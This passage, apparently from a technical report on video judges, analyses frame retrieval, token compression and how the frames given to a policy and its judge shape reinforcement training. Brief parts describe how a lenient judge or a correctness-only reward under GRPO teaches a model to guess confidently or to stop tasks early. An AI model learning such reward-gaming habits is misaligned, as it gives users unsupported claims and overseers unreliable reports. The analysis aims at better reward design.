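Each of the 17 judges received 128 frames. For retrieval, the software cut the videos into 30-second chunks and turned the frames and transcript of each chunk into one vector. It ranked the chunks by their similarity to the question and took two frames from each of the top 64. For uniform sampling, it took one frame every 47 minutes across the whole 100 hours. In both cases, the judge also received the audio or transcript of the chunks that the frames came from. The table shows the accuracy of some judges.

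| Judge | Type | Uniform | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | general, commercial | 71.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | general, commercial | 69.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | general, commercial | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | general, run through its developer's service | 65.7% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | general, open | 49.2% | 59.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | general, open | 52.4% | 56.2% |
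| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-Reward | fine-tuned as a judge | 54.3% | 52.7% |
| VideoJudge-7B | fine-tuned as a judge | 49.0% | 47.8% |
| VideoJudge-3B | fine-tuned as a judge | 48.3% | 48.3% |

All 14 general-purpose judges did better with retrieval, by four points on average. Each score has a sampling error of about two points, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all of them are. Results within a domain are much noisier because each domain has only 90 pairs. Retrieval raised Qwen-3.8-Max's score by 17 points on education and lowered it by 5 on art.

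Gemma-4-26B gained the most, 10.5 points, but it started at chance and is still an unreliable judge. Swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on about half the pairs, and it picked the first answer about 70% of the time. It chose the better answer in both orders for 35.1% of pairs, compared with 65.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Retrieval changes the narration that a judge receives as well as the frames, so these gains don't measure the value of better frames alone.

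The three judges fine-tuned for the task gained nothing from retrieval. *PlaylistEval* suggests that training on short clips didn't prepare them to find and combine evidence from a 100-hour collection. This is plausible, but small general-purpose models also did badly, with most scoring between 44% and 57% even with retrieval. The choice of pairs may also have contributed. The benchmark kept only pairs that at least one of two fairly weak open judges got wrong, which lowers the scores of any model that makes similar mistakes. This could explain why Gemma-4-E4B scored 44.3%, clearly below chance. VideoDRM and VideoGRM were not among the 17 judges, so it is unknown whether they would benefit from retrieval.

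### Finding the right half hour, then the right second

To see how much a perfect search would help, *PlaylistEval* limited the search to the two segments known to contain the evidence, about an hour of video in total. The table compares this with retrieval from the whole domain.

| Judge | Retrieval from about 100 hours | Retrieval from the two correct segments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.7-Flash | 67.5% | 73.6% |
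| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 59.5% | 63.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 59.7% | 62.9% |

The gains are only 3 to 6 points, but this is a weak form of oracle evidence. 128 frames spread evenly over an hour are 28 seconds apart, so the deciding moment can easily fall between them. Gemma-4-26B scored the same 62.9% when it received evenly spaced frames from those two segments. For this judge, retrieval helped by finding the right part of the collection, and choosing among the chunks there added nothing.

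The human raters had much better evidence. A model with access to both full segments picked out short clips for each part of the question and each sentence of the accurate answer, and the website underlined the differences between the two answers. The gap between 75.4% for the best judge and 93.0% for the human raters therefore reflects a difference in evidence as well as ability. The model found the clips through a kind of claim-based search that started from a known correct answer, which an ordinary judge doesn't have.

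*PlaylistEval* also tested the retriever separately by having it rank the few hundred segments in each domain. Both needed segments were in the top ten for 37.9% of questions, compared with 0.11% for a random ranking. An index built from frames or transcripts alone did worse, at 30% to 33%. At least one needed segment was in the top ten for 79.0% of questions, so the retriever often found only half of the evidence. These figures don't measure the share of pairs for which the judge received the deciding frame. Judging a pair may depend on a detail in just one segment, and retrieving the right segment doesn't guarantee a frame of the right moment.

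For a closer look at the failures, the researchers inspected 100 pairs that the strongest judges got wrong.

| Cause of the error | Share of the 100 pairs |
|---|---|
| The retriever missed the deciding evidence | about 61% |
| The retriever found the right chunk, but neither frame showed the deciding moment | about 15% |
| The judge received the evidence but reasoned badly about it | about 16% |
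| The judge misread the deciding frame | about 6% |
| The benchmark's label was probably wrong | about 2% |

In one case of poor frame sampling, the answer depended on an on-screen label that read "spiny dogfish". The retriever found both segments, but none of the 128 frames showed the label. All four judges relied instead on the transcript, which named a different species in an unrelated passage, and chose the wrong answer.

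Such misses are expected with two frames per chunk. If the frames are 15 seconds apart, a one-second event in a retrieved chunk has about a 7% chance of appearing in a frame. Taking 16 frames from each of eight chunks would use the same budget and reduce the spacing to about two seconds, but the retriever would be more likely to miss a relevant segment entirely. *PlaylistEval* kept the number of chunks and the number of frames per chunk fixed, so it doesn't show which choice is better. Its settings also don't suit short videos. The workshop video has only 20 chunks, so the retriever would select all of them and give the judge 40 frames.

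In the audit, the deciding frame was missing in about three-quarters of these errors, but better retrieval wouldn't necessarily correct that many. The judges may have lacked the deciding frame just as often on pairs they got right, which nobody audited. A judge given the right frame might also still misread it.

The benchmark's resolution test has a similar limit. Raising the image resolution for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from low to high changed its accuracy from 59.5% to 60.8% and doubled the cost, while medium resolution gave 58.4%. Allowing Gemma-4-26B four times as many visual tokens per frame lowered its accuracy from 59.7% to 57.6%. All of these differences are small enough to be chance. *PlaylistEval* concludes that the main difficulty is finding the evidence, and that seeing it clearly matters less. But these tests used frames retrieved from the full collection, and higher resolution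 can't help when the deciding frame is missing. Repeating the test with frames known to show the deciding moment would show whether detail matters, and the result could well be different when the evidence is as small as a warning light six pixels wide.

Written reasoning affected Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy more than retrieval or resolution did. Accuracy rose from 51.7% with minimal reasoning to 59.2% at the next higher setting, then levelled off. Retrieval added 4.6 points.

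### Why one frame every 47 minutes still gives 71%

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 71.0% with frames 47 minutes apart, which is more than those frames can plausibly explain. The evidence cited for the accurate answer covers between about 1 and 7.5 minutes of each segment. A uniformly sampled frame therefore lands in the cited evidence for a given segment between 2% and 16% of the time. Even at the top of that range, the chance of hitting it in at least one of the two segments is only

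$$1 - (1 - 0.16)^2 \approx 0.29.$$

Even if any such frame were enough to decide the pair correctly, and the judge guessed at random without one, its expected accuracy would be $0.29 + 0.71 \times 0.5$, or about 65%. The judge must therefore be using other information as well.

Some of that help may come from the rest of the collection. A series often uses the same people and sets, so a frame from one episode can suggest what another looked like. The judge also gets the narration from the sampled chunks. With 128 separate chunks, this is about an hour of speech, or 1% of the collection, so it will seldom include the relevant passage, but the judge can learn the subject matter from it.

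The transcripts may matter more with retrieval. For judges given both retrieved frames and transcripts, removing the frames lowered scores by only 2 to 7 points, and removing the transcripts instead lowered them by about as much. A judge that scores above 70% with both would therefore keep most of its lead over chance without the frames. None of the reported settings removes both the frames and the transcripts, so they don't show how well a judge would score by reading only the two answers.

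It could get quite far, because the benchmark's text-only filter is lenient. Two strong models ranked the accurate answer and its four altered versions without the video, and the benchmark rejected the set only if both models picked the correct order out of 120 possible ones. If either model swaps two neighbouring answers, it still ranks nine of the ten pairs correctly, but the set passes. The models didn't receive the transcript either, so the filter doesn't test the benchmark's claim that someone who has read the transcript can't see the errors.

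Answer length also partly predicts which answer is better. The longer answer is better in only 41.7% of pairs, so a judge that always chose the shorter one would score about 58%, ignoring ties in length. Nine of the 17 judges scored lower than that with retrieved frames.

These weaknesses affect the scores more than the gains from retrieval. A judge compares the same answers under both kinds of sampling, so clues in their wording can't easily explain why retrieval raises its accuracy. These clues may also shrink the measured gain, because retrieval can't improve the verdict on a pair that the judge already gets right from the text. The 4.4-point gain for Gemini 3.7 Flash is therefore better evidence about retrieval than its 71.0% score is about judging from sparse frames.

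### Letting the judge take a second look

A selector chooses frames before the judge has examined any. Alternatively, the judge can request more frames after identifying what is missing. *PlaylistEval* tested this with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on the two correct segments. The model scored 65.9% when it could fetch its own evidence and 63.9% with a fixed set of frames, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

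Stronger results come from two reward models that judge generated videos. *VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to compare two clips made from the same prompt. The model starts with four frames from each clip and can request others by frame number. To save context, it summarizes each new batch of frames in writing and keeps the images for only a limited number of rounds.

The table compares VR-Thinker with UnifiedReward-Think, a reward model that also writes out its reasoning but can't request frames. The figures exclude tied pairs.

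| Benchmark | UnifiedReward-Think, 8 frames | UnifiedReward-Think, 32 frames | VR-Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 80.4% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 79.1% | 79.8% | 80.5% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 71.9% | 72.5% | 75.6% |

VR-Thinker beats the 8-frame version of UnifiedReward-Think by 1.4 to 3.7 points overall and by 2.9 to 5.2 points on the longest tenth of the videos. The two models had different training data, so frame requests may not explain the whole lead. A more direct test replaced the requested frames with random ones from the same videos, and accuracy clearly fell. On one GPU, VR-Thinker took 7.6 seconds per comparison, while UnifiedReward-Think took 5.4 seconds with 8 frames and 10.3 seconds with 32.

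*Thinking with Frames* (Wang, Liao et al., 2026) uses a fixed rule instead of requests. Its model, REACT, scores individual frames for distortions such as extra limbs or objects that pass through each other. It first scores frames at half the intended sampling rate. If some score badly, it picks the remaining frames from close to those. If all score well, it picks them from the gaps between the frames already scored. On 500 pairs of videos, this raised accuracy from 72.5% to 81.3% without ties, and from 51.9% to 61.0% with ties, using the same number of frames.

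Part of REACT's gain may come from averaging the final score over all the sampled frames. Extra frames near a distortion give it more weight in that average, even if they show nothing new. The method also depends on neighbouring frames having similar distortions, so that the first pass suggests where to look.

The order claim about the workshop offers a similar hint. With 64 evenly spaced frames, one may show the guard up and the blade still, while the next, 9.4 seconds later, shows the guard down and the blade turning. The judge can request the frame halfway between them. If it shows the guard down and the blade still, the guard came down first. Otherwise, it shows which half of the gap contains the two seconds between the events, and the judge can repeat the step there. The gap shrinks from 9.4 seconds to 4.7 and then to 2.35, and the midpoint of a 2.35-second gap must fall within those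 two seconds. Three extra frames are therefore enough, provided that the guard and the saw each changed state only once and the judge reads the frames correctly. Uniform sampling needs 300 frames for the same guarantee.

A half-second flash leaves no such hint, because the frames before and after it look the same. A judge checking that the light never flashed could keep requesting frames without learning where to look next. VR-Thinker showed a mild form of this problem when a prompt described a girl walking and one clip showed only an empty street. The model requested more frames to look for her. A judge that can request frames therefore needs a limit on how many it may see, and a way to abstain if it reaches that limit without enough evidence.

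## Token compression: more frames with less detail in each

To catch a brief event at an unknown time, a judge needs closely spaced frames across the whole video, and at full detail those frames may not fit into its context. Token compression reduces the number of tokens per frame by removing or merging some of them. It works only on frames that have already been sampled, so it can't recover a moment that fell between two of them. It helps with missed moments only if developers use the freed context for more frames.

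Most of the evidence comes from question-answering models. The exception is a judge of screen recordings, described at the end of the section.

### How compression removes tokens

Spatial pooling compresses every part of a frame equally, whether it shows a blank wall or a warning light. Molmo2, for example, pools each 3 by 3 block of patches (the small squares the encoder divides a frame into) into one token, which leaves 81 tokens per frame. The methods below instead remove more from some parts of the video than from others.

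Spatial pruning removes tokens within a frame. Some methods drop tokens from large uniform areas. Others rank tokens by attention, the weight that the encoder gives one token while processing the rest, and keep the highest-ranked ones.

Temporal pruning compares tokens at the same position in neighbouring frames and removes or merges them if their cosine similarity is above a threshold. This can miss a slow change, because each frame may closely resemble the one before it even though the last looks nothing like the first. Comparing each token with the last one kept at that position avoids the problem, since small differences then add up until the similarity falls below the threshold.

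Some software drops whole frames that resemble their neighbours, which is more likely to lose small events than dropping individual tokens. Suppose a frame has 256 tokens, and a flash lowers the similarity of one token to 0.5 while the others stay at 1. The average similarity is 0.998, so a rule that drops frames above 0.99 would discard the only frame that shows the flash. A token-by-token comparison would keep the token that changed.

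Query-guided pruning keeps the visual tokens that seem relevant to the text, with relevance usually measured by the attention between the question and those tokens. *OccamToken* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on still images. From one photo of a kitchen, the method kept 9 tokens for a question about a knife in a knife block and 17 for a question about whether there were refrigerators to the left of the stove. A judge's text includes the responses, so this pruning can introduce the same bias as retrieval. A pointwise judge could receive different parts of the same frame for each response.

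### What 32,768 tokens can buy

Suppose a judge has room for 32,768 visual tokens. With $n$ tokens per frame, a video of $L$ seconds has a frame spacing of

$$\frac{nL}{32{,}768}\ \text{seconds}.$$

Using a quarter of the tokens per frame therefore allows four times as many frames, spaced a quarter as far apart. The table applies this to the ten-minute workshop video. Each frame is 448 by 448 pixels and is divided into equal squares, one per token. The warning light is 6 pixels wide.

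| Tokens per frame | Frames | Spacing | Chance of a frame between guard closing and saw starting | Chance of a frame in a half-second flash | Share of a token's area that the light fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 4.7 s | 43% | 11% | 4.6% |
| 64 | 512 | 1.2 s | 100% | 43% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 0.3 s | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |

The claim about the order of events benefits most from compressing to 64 tokens per frame, because at least one frame is then sure to fall in the two seconds between the guard closing and the saw starting. The guard is large enough that a coarse grid may still show its position, but compression can remove the motion blur or sawdust that shows whether the blade is turning.

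None of these settings captures enough frames to check the count claim. At 64 tokens per frame, two or three frames fall within the burst of knocking. At 16 tokens per frame, eight or nine do, but counting five knocks takes at least ten. Sampling the whole video at more than four frames per second would leave at most 13 tokens per frame, probably too few to show whether a hand is up or down.

The rare-event claim depends on a trade-off. Let $q(n)$ be the chance that the judge recognises a lit warning light in a frame with $n$ tokens. Its chance of detecting a flash of $d$ seconds is then

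$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{32{,}768\,d}{nL}\right) \times q(n).$$

Going from 256 tokens per frame to 64 makes the first factor four times as large, so it improves detection if $q$ stays above a quarter of its old value. Suppose the judge recognises the light 80% of the time at 256 tokens, which gives it about a 9% overall chance of detecting the flash. If recognition drops to 30% at 64 tokens, the overall chance rises to 13%, but if it drops to 10%, the overall chance falls to 4%. If the light disappears within its token, even 2,048 frames can't show whether it flashed.

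Temporal pruning could add frames with less loss of detail here because the camera is fixed. If only 5% of the 256 tokens changed from one frame to the next, each frame would need about 13 tokens, and the parts that changed would lose no detail. The same token budget would then cover about 2,500 frames, or just over four per second. This is an ideal case, since camera noise and flickering lights change many tokens that show nothing of interest. The encoder would also have to process all 2,500 frames, at least in its early layers, before the software could identify which tokens to remove.

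### Small average losses and larger losses on motion

*Unified Spatio-Temporal Token Scoring for Efficient Video VLMs* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much performance a question-answering model loses when it learns to work with fewer tokens. The method, STTS, adds a small scoring network after an early layer of the encoder in a 4-billion-parameter version of Molmo2. The network scores the importance of each block of patches, using that block and the same block from the previous frame. STTS then removes the lowest-scoring share of tokens across the whole video, so a frame with a lot of movement can keep more tokens than a still one. It keeps every token from the first frame, and it doesn't use the question when choosing which tokens to remove.

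The network learns partly from the model's errors on questions and partly from an extra loss for each block,

$$\left(S_t - (1 - \cos(x_{t-1}, x_t))\right)^2,$$

where $S_t$ is the score and $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ are the features of the block in the two frames. The loss pushes the score down when a block hardly changes. It matters a great deal. Without it, the method did worse than removing tokens at random.

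The table gives accuracy for up to 64 frames. Each pruning rate required a separately trained model.

| Benchmark | No pruning | 30% removed | 40% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 tests | 63.0% | 62.8% | 62.1% | 62.3% |
| NExT-QA (everyday activities) | 83.9% | 84.1% | 83.6% | 83.7% |
| Video-MME (mixed questions) | 62.8% | 63.4% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| TOMATO (reasoning about time) | 36.5% | 35.6% | 34.6% | 35.1% |
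| MotionBench (fine-grained motion) | 61.0% | 59.2% | 59.2% | 58.2% |

Removing half the tokens lowered the average score by 0.7 points and the MotionBench score by 2.8. Removing 30% barely changed the average, but MotionBench still fell by 1.8 points. These losses are small, and some of the variation must be noise, since the model averaged slightly better with 50% removed than with 40%. However, scores fell at all three rates on MotionBench and TOMATO, the tests in the table that depend most directly on movement and time.

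Average accuracy can hide a large loss on a small share of questions. If 2% of questions depend on a brief or repeated event, and accuracy on those questions drops from 60% to 30%, the average falls by only 0.6 points. A small improvement on the other questions would cancel out that drop.

Many of the questions also need little visual detail. With no visual tokens, the model still averaged 44.6%. Randomly removing half the tokens lowered the average by 1.6 points, to 61.4%, and removing 90% lowered it to 54.8%. Since random deletion lowers the average so little, a stable average is weak evidence that a compression method keeps the small details a judge might need.

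Zhang and colleagues also tested using the saved tokens for more frames. They ran the pruned models on seven long-video tests, adding enough frames to match the number of visual tokens in the original 64 frames.

| Tokens removed | Frames | Average on long videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 59.0% |
| 30% | 92 | 60.1% |
| 40% | 107 | 59.0% |
| 50% | 128 | 59.4% |

With the same number of tokens, trading detail for more frames raised the overall score by at most 1.1 points, and the mildest pruning did best. Some tests improved more. On LVBench, which uses very long videos, the score rose from 42.0% to 44.9% with 92 frames. Even 128 frames are far apart in an hour-long video, so the extra frames probably helped by showing more scenes and rarely by catching brief events. The experiment left out MotionBench and TOMATO, so it doesn't show whether extra frames can make up for the losses on motion.

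### Keeping detail where a frame is complex

FoveaTree, a method that needs no training, tries to compress plain areas more than detailed ones. As Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FoveaTree*, describe it, the method starts with blocks of 8 by 8 cells, where each cell corresponds to one token. For a region $R$ of $m$ cells, it scales each cell's features $z_p$ to length 1 and calculates

$$D(R) = m - \left\lVert \sum_{p \in R} z_p \right\rVert.$$

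$D$ is zero if all the cells are identical, because their sum then has length $m$, and it grows as the cells differ more. The method splits a region into quarters if this lowers the total $D$ by more than 0.005, subject to a limit on the number of regions. It then drops regions that are still 4 by 4 cells or larger, averages each 2 by 2 region into one token, and keeps single cells as they are. Partway through the language model, a second step uses attention from the question to reduce each frame to its token budget.

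This rule can remove a small warning light. If a 4 by 4 region has fifteen identical cells of plain wall and one cell containing the light, the formula splits the region only when the light's cell has a cosine similarity to the others below about 0.97. Otherwise the method drops all sixteen cells before the question has any influence. A light that is on but fills less than 5% of its cell may or may not change the features that much, so developers would have to measure this for their own encoder.

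The losses are very small on ordinary benchmarks. Meng and colleagues tested two question-answering models on five question sets and one captioning task. The "overall" columns give the average score relative to the unpruned model. The last row shows ToMe, an older method that merges similar tokens.

| Tokens kept | InternVL3.5-8B, overall | InternVL3.5-8B, VNBench | Qwen3-VL-8B, overall | Qwen3-VL-8B, VNBench |
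|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 59.9% | 100% | 58.6% |
| 50% | 100.7% | 60.0% | 99.7% | 58.6% |
| 30% | 100.6% | 59.3% | 99.4% | 58.3% |
| 10% | 99.4% | 59.3% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| 10%, ToMe | 87.1% | 51.9% | 85.0% | 49.6% |

VNBench is the most relevant of these tests because models must find, order and count artificial elements added to videos. Accuracy fell by less than a point even with 10% of the tokens. The main results combine the three tasks into one score, though, so a gain on finding could hide a loss on counting. The added elements are also easier to notice than a six-pixel light.

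Meng and colleagues did report some tasks separately for three older methods, ToMe, VisionZip and FrameFusion, which lost more on counting and on reading small text than their average losses would predict. FoveaTree did better than all three on these tasks. But "counting" here means counting distinct objects, which are easier to preserve than repetitions of one action. FoveaTree compresses each frame separately, and Meng and colleagues list its lack of explicit temporal processing as a limitation.

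The percentage of tokens kept can also overstate how many extra frames a method allows. With 30% of the tokens, FoveaTree ran InternVL3.5 only 1.24 times as fast, and peak memory fell from 20.3 to 19.4 GiB. Keeping only 10% did not reduce peak memory further. Part of the pruning happens at layer 18 of the language model, so the earlier layers still process many of the tokens. STTS removes tokens inside the encoder, which makes its savings easier to use for extra frames. Removing half the visual tokens made the model 1.6 times as fast with 128 frames and 2.2 times as fast with 256.

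### Events that the model invents

Heavy compression can also make a model report things that didn't happen. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs*, compared multiple-choice tests with EventHallusion, a test of whether a model invents events. EventHallusion has one part with yes-or-no questions and another where the model describes the video. The question-answering model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, received 32 frames with 196 tokens each. The table gives the results when the compression methods kept 10% of these tokens.

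| Pruning method | Yes-or-no questions | Descriptions | Average relative loss on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 38.7% | – |
| VisionZip | 50.4% | 28.2% | 7.4% |
| VisionZip with SToP | 60.4% | 36.1% | 3.3% |
| FastVid | 49.6% | 31.5% | 5.1% |
| FastVid with SToP | 60.2% | 36.8% | 2.9% |
| HoliTom | 60.9% | 36.8% | 3.2% |
| HoliTom with SToP | 62.6% | 39.7% | 2.0% |

With VisionZip, the model's score fell by about 7% on multiple-choice questions but by 20% on yes-or-no questions, where it did no better than chance. A developer who checked only the multiple-choice results would have missed the larger drop. The yes-or-no questions are also closer to a judge's task, since a judge has to decide whether a stated event took place.

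Kim and colleagues trace much of the damage to "sink tokens", which attract high attention at the same position in frame after frame but show little of interest. Methods that rank tokens by attention keep them, which leaves too little room for useful ones. VisionZip and FastVid prune within frames. HoliTom also prunes across frames, which removes many sink tokens because they hardly change. When Kim and colleagues turned off HoliTom's pruning across frames, it kept 384 sink tokens instead of 66.

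The proposed remedy, SToP, adds up the attention each position receives over the whole video and lowers the rank of positions with a high total. It recovered most of the losses for VisionZip and FastVid. On EventHallusion, VisionZip did better using 16 frames with SToP than 64 frames without it, so choosing better tokens helped more than using four times as many frames.

A fixed camera could be a problem for this method. The saw and its guard stay in the same place throughout the workshop video and may attract attention in every frame, so SToP could misclassify their tokens as sink tokens. A warning light that attracts attention only when it flashes would be less likely to be removed, as long as a frame captures the flash and the encoder represents it.

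### A judge trained on compressed screen recordings

*Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies compression to a judge called ExeVRM. Given an instruction and a recording of an AI agent using a computer, ExeVRM decides whether the agent completed the task. This resembles checking the claim "the agent did what the user asked", although ExeVRM doesn't assess a written response. The recording has one screenshot after each action, and ExeVRM receives at most 100 screenshots.

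In these recordings, success may depend on a small detail such as a short piece of text or a dialog box. A screenshot at 720p takes 880 tokens in Qwen3-VL, the model that Song and colleagues fine-tuned. Since Qwen3-VL merges frames in pairs, 100 screenshots would take 44,000 tokens without pruning.

ExeVRM prunes tokens both spatially and temporally, and keeps only those that survive both steps. Spatial pruning links neighbouring patches with similar features and removes any linked area of more than 40 patches, such as an empty desktop. Temporal pruning compares each token with the last distinct one at the same position and removes it if their cosine similarity is above 0.9999. This threshold removes only near-identical tokens, which suits screenshots, where an unchanged toolbar can be the same down to the pixel, but it would probably remove far fewer tokens from noisy camera footage.

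The training data, ExeVR-53k, contain about 53,000 recordings labelled as successes or failures. Some of the failures are successful recordings paired with plausible but mismatched instructions written by GPT-5.2. Song and colleagues tested the judge on 789 recordings, about half of them successes. Recall is the share of successes that the judge accepts. The values in the last column are approximate, calculated from the published precision and recall.

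| Judge and input | Accuracy | Recall | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 360p, no pruning | 79.3% | 77.8% | 19% |
| 4B, 720p, spatial pruning | 77.6% | 72.6% | 16% |
| 4B, 720p, temporal pruning | 80.3% | 79.3% | 18% |
| 4B, 720p, both | 80.1% | 82.5% | 22% |
| 8B, 360p, no pruning | 81.5% | 80.5% | 17% |
| 8B, 720p, both | 84.7% | 87.7% | 18% |

The larger judge scored 3.2 points higher with pruned screenshots at 720p than with unpruned ones at 360p. Most of its advantage over ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 67.7%, came from fine-tuning, since the fine-tuned judge already reached 81.5% at 360p. The smaller judge gained only 0.8 points from higher resolution, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.4 points on each score.

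Spatial pruning alone did worst. Song and colleagues suggest that it sometimes removes faint but decisive details, while temporal pruning preserves the changes that show whether a task succeeded. Temporal pruning alone also keeps more tokens. With 50 frames, training used about 68 GiB of memory with temporal pruning, 56 GiB with spatial pruning and just under 50 GiB with both. But the number of tokens doesn't fully explain the scores, because the judge that used both kinds of pruning kept the fewest tokens and still scored 2.5 points higher than the one that used only spatial pruning. Repeated training runs would show how much of this difference is chance.

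Adding spatial pruning to temporal pruning made the judge accept more successes but also more failures, so it became no better at telling them apart. If the verdicts serve as training rewards, the extra false acceptances could teach an agent to stop before the task is done.

The experiment didn't test unpruned screenshots at 720p, so it can't show how much pruning reduces accuracy. It does show that pruning can make a higher resolution feasible, and that this may help more than keeping every token of a blurrier image.

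The spatial pruning could lose brief events because it removes a merged token if it prunes that area in either frame of the pair. For example, the first frame might show an unlit lamp that blends into a plain wall, and the second might show the lamp flashing. If the method prunes the lamp's position in the first frame, it also loses the flash in the second, even though the sampler selected that frame.

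### Compression against frame selection

A developer with a limited token budget can compress many frames or select a few and keep more detail in each. Neither Song and colleagues nor the three video question-answering studies compare these options for a judge when both use the same number of tokens.

The closest comparison comes from four prompts that Song and colleagues tried with the original Qwen3-VL models. Two prompts supplied only one or two screenshots at 720p, and the other two supplied every screenshot at 360p. On recordings from Mac and Windows computers, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.0% and 78.2% with the few sharp screenshots and 51.0% and 63.5% with the full sequences. But only the prompts with few screenshots included a written history of the agent's actions, and the number of visual tokens also differed, so the results can't isolate the effect of sharper images.

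A fair comparison of compression and frame selection would use the same judge, responses and number of visual tokens for both. For the workshop, it could compare 512 evenly spaced frames of 64 tokens each with 128 selected frames of 256 tokens each. It should also report total running time, because both methods require computation before the judge starts.

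## Whether the policy and the judge should see the same frames

During training, the policy and the judge each get frames from a sampler with its own frame budget. Developers can give both models the same frames, or give the judge more, fewer or different ones. The choice affects which mistakes the judge can catch and what the policy learns to say when its own frames aren't enough to answer a question.

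### True claims and supported claims

Suppose the policy receives 180 frames of the workshop video, with the warning light dark in all of them, and generates the claim that the light never flashed. Even if the claim is true, it is a lucky guess, because the frames can't rule out a flash between two of them.

A judge needs to see as much of the video as possible to check whether a claim is true, but it needs the policy's own frames to check whether they support the claim. Support matters for training because rewarding a true but unsupported claim reinforces the habit of filling gaps with the most likely statement, and a policy with that habit will make false claims about other videos.

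A claim can also be false even though the sampled frames support it. For example, the guard may be down in every frame that shows the saw running, but the worker lifted it for a second between two of those frames. Penalising the policy for this mistake teaches it little, and a larger frame budget would be a better fix.

Many training pipelines check only whether the answer is correct. In *FrameMind* (2025), a multiple-choice or numerical answer earns the accuracy reward only if it matches the reference answer exactly. For open-ended questions, GPT-4o mini judges the response using the question and the reference answer, but no frames. It can check whether the response is correct, but without the frames it can't distinguish a lucky guess from an answer based on what the policy saw.

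### Five arrangements

| Judge's frames | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses | Behaviour the reward encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the policy's | Misread frames, and claims that go beyond the frames if the judge checks for support | Anything that happened between the frames | Careful claims if the judge demands support, confident claims about the gaps if it doesn't |
| The policy's frames and more | The same errors, plus claims that the extra frames contradict | Events that fall between the denser frames | True claims, including lucky guesses |
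| An independent sample | Claims that its own frames contradict | Misreadings of frames it doesn't have | Describing what lasts and leaving out brief events |
| Fewer frames | Errors about scenes that last | Most errors about brief events | Vagueness with a strict judge, invented detail with a lenient one |
| Only frames the policy cites | Citations that don't show what the policy claims | Contrary evidence in other frames | Citing evidence, but only the favourable part |

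If the policy and the judge see the same frames, they miss the same events, and no judge can recover them, as the proof about twin videos showed. If the judge instead gets the policy's 180 frames and another 180 halfway between them, it sees 60% of one-second flashes instead of 30%. The judge's prompt should mark which frames the policy had. Otherwise, a judge that sees a flash in an extra frame may mark the policy down for saying "I cannot tell", which was the right response to the frames the policy had.

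Giving the judge an independent sample of frames works badly for brief events. When the policy's frames include a one-second flash, a separate random sample of 180 frames includes it only 30% of the time, so a judge that rejects whatever it can't see would reject 70% of true reports. If the judge's frames fall exactly halfway between the policy's, no one-second flash can appear in both sets, so the judge would reject every true report and the policy would learn not to mention flashes.

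The problem is worse when the judge has fewer frames. With 16 frames, a one-second flash has a 2.7% chance of appearing in the judge's input. A strict judge would reject nearly every true report of a flash, and a lenient judge would accept nearly every invented report. Developers can create this mismatch by accident if they train a policy on 180 frames and use a commercial model with a low frame cap as the judge.

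Citations work best for a claim that a single frame can prove, such as "the light flashed". They can't prove that the light never flashed, because the policy can choose to cite only dark frames. For the order claim, the policy could cite a frame with the guard down and the blade still, and leave out a later one with the guard up and the blade turning.

### What guessing pays

Suppose the light flashes in half of all videos, and the policy's frames catch a flash 30% of the time when there is one, which are the earlier odds for a one-second flash and 180 frames. If the policy sees no flash, there is still a 41% chance that there was one, so the claim "it never flashed" has a 59% chance of being true.

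The table gives the expected reward for two responses in this situation.

| Reward | "It never flashed" | "I cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a true claim, otherwise 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 1 for a true claim, −1 for a false one, 0 for "I cannot tell" | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 for any claim that the policy's frames don't contradict, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for a true claim that the policy's frames support, 0.2 for "I cannot tell" when they don't settle the question, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

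Under a correctness reward, guessing is the better strategy even though 41% of the guesses are false. A judge that sees the same frames and accepts any answer they don't contradict encourages guessing even more. Only the reward that checks whether the frames support the answer favours "I cannot tell". Without the 0.2 credit for saying so, both responses would earn nothing and the reward would favour neither.

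One obvious alternative is a harsher penalty for false claims. In expected reward, abstaining becomes better than guessing once the penalty exceeds about 1.43. But many video models are trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which can cancel the effect. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and gives each an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

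where $r_i$ is the reward for the response, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose a share $p$ of the responses in the group say "it never flashed" and the rest say "I cannot tell". The guess has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ if its reward is higher and $-\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ if its reward is lower, regardless of the size of the penalty. Since the guess gets the higher reward in 59% of cases and the lower reward in 41%, training favours guessing on average. The same happens if the correctness reward gives a fixed credit below 1 for "I cannot tell". A support check avoids this problem because it gives "I cannot tell" a higher reward than the guess whether or not there was a flash.

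This calculation assumes that every group contains only those two responses and that there are no other rewards. Rewards for length or format would change the numbers, and the size of the penalty would matter again if training did not divide by $\sigma_r$.

### Correct answers without the evidence

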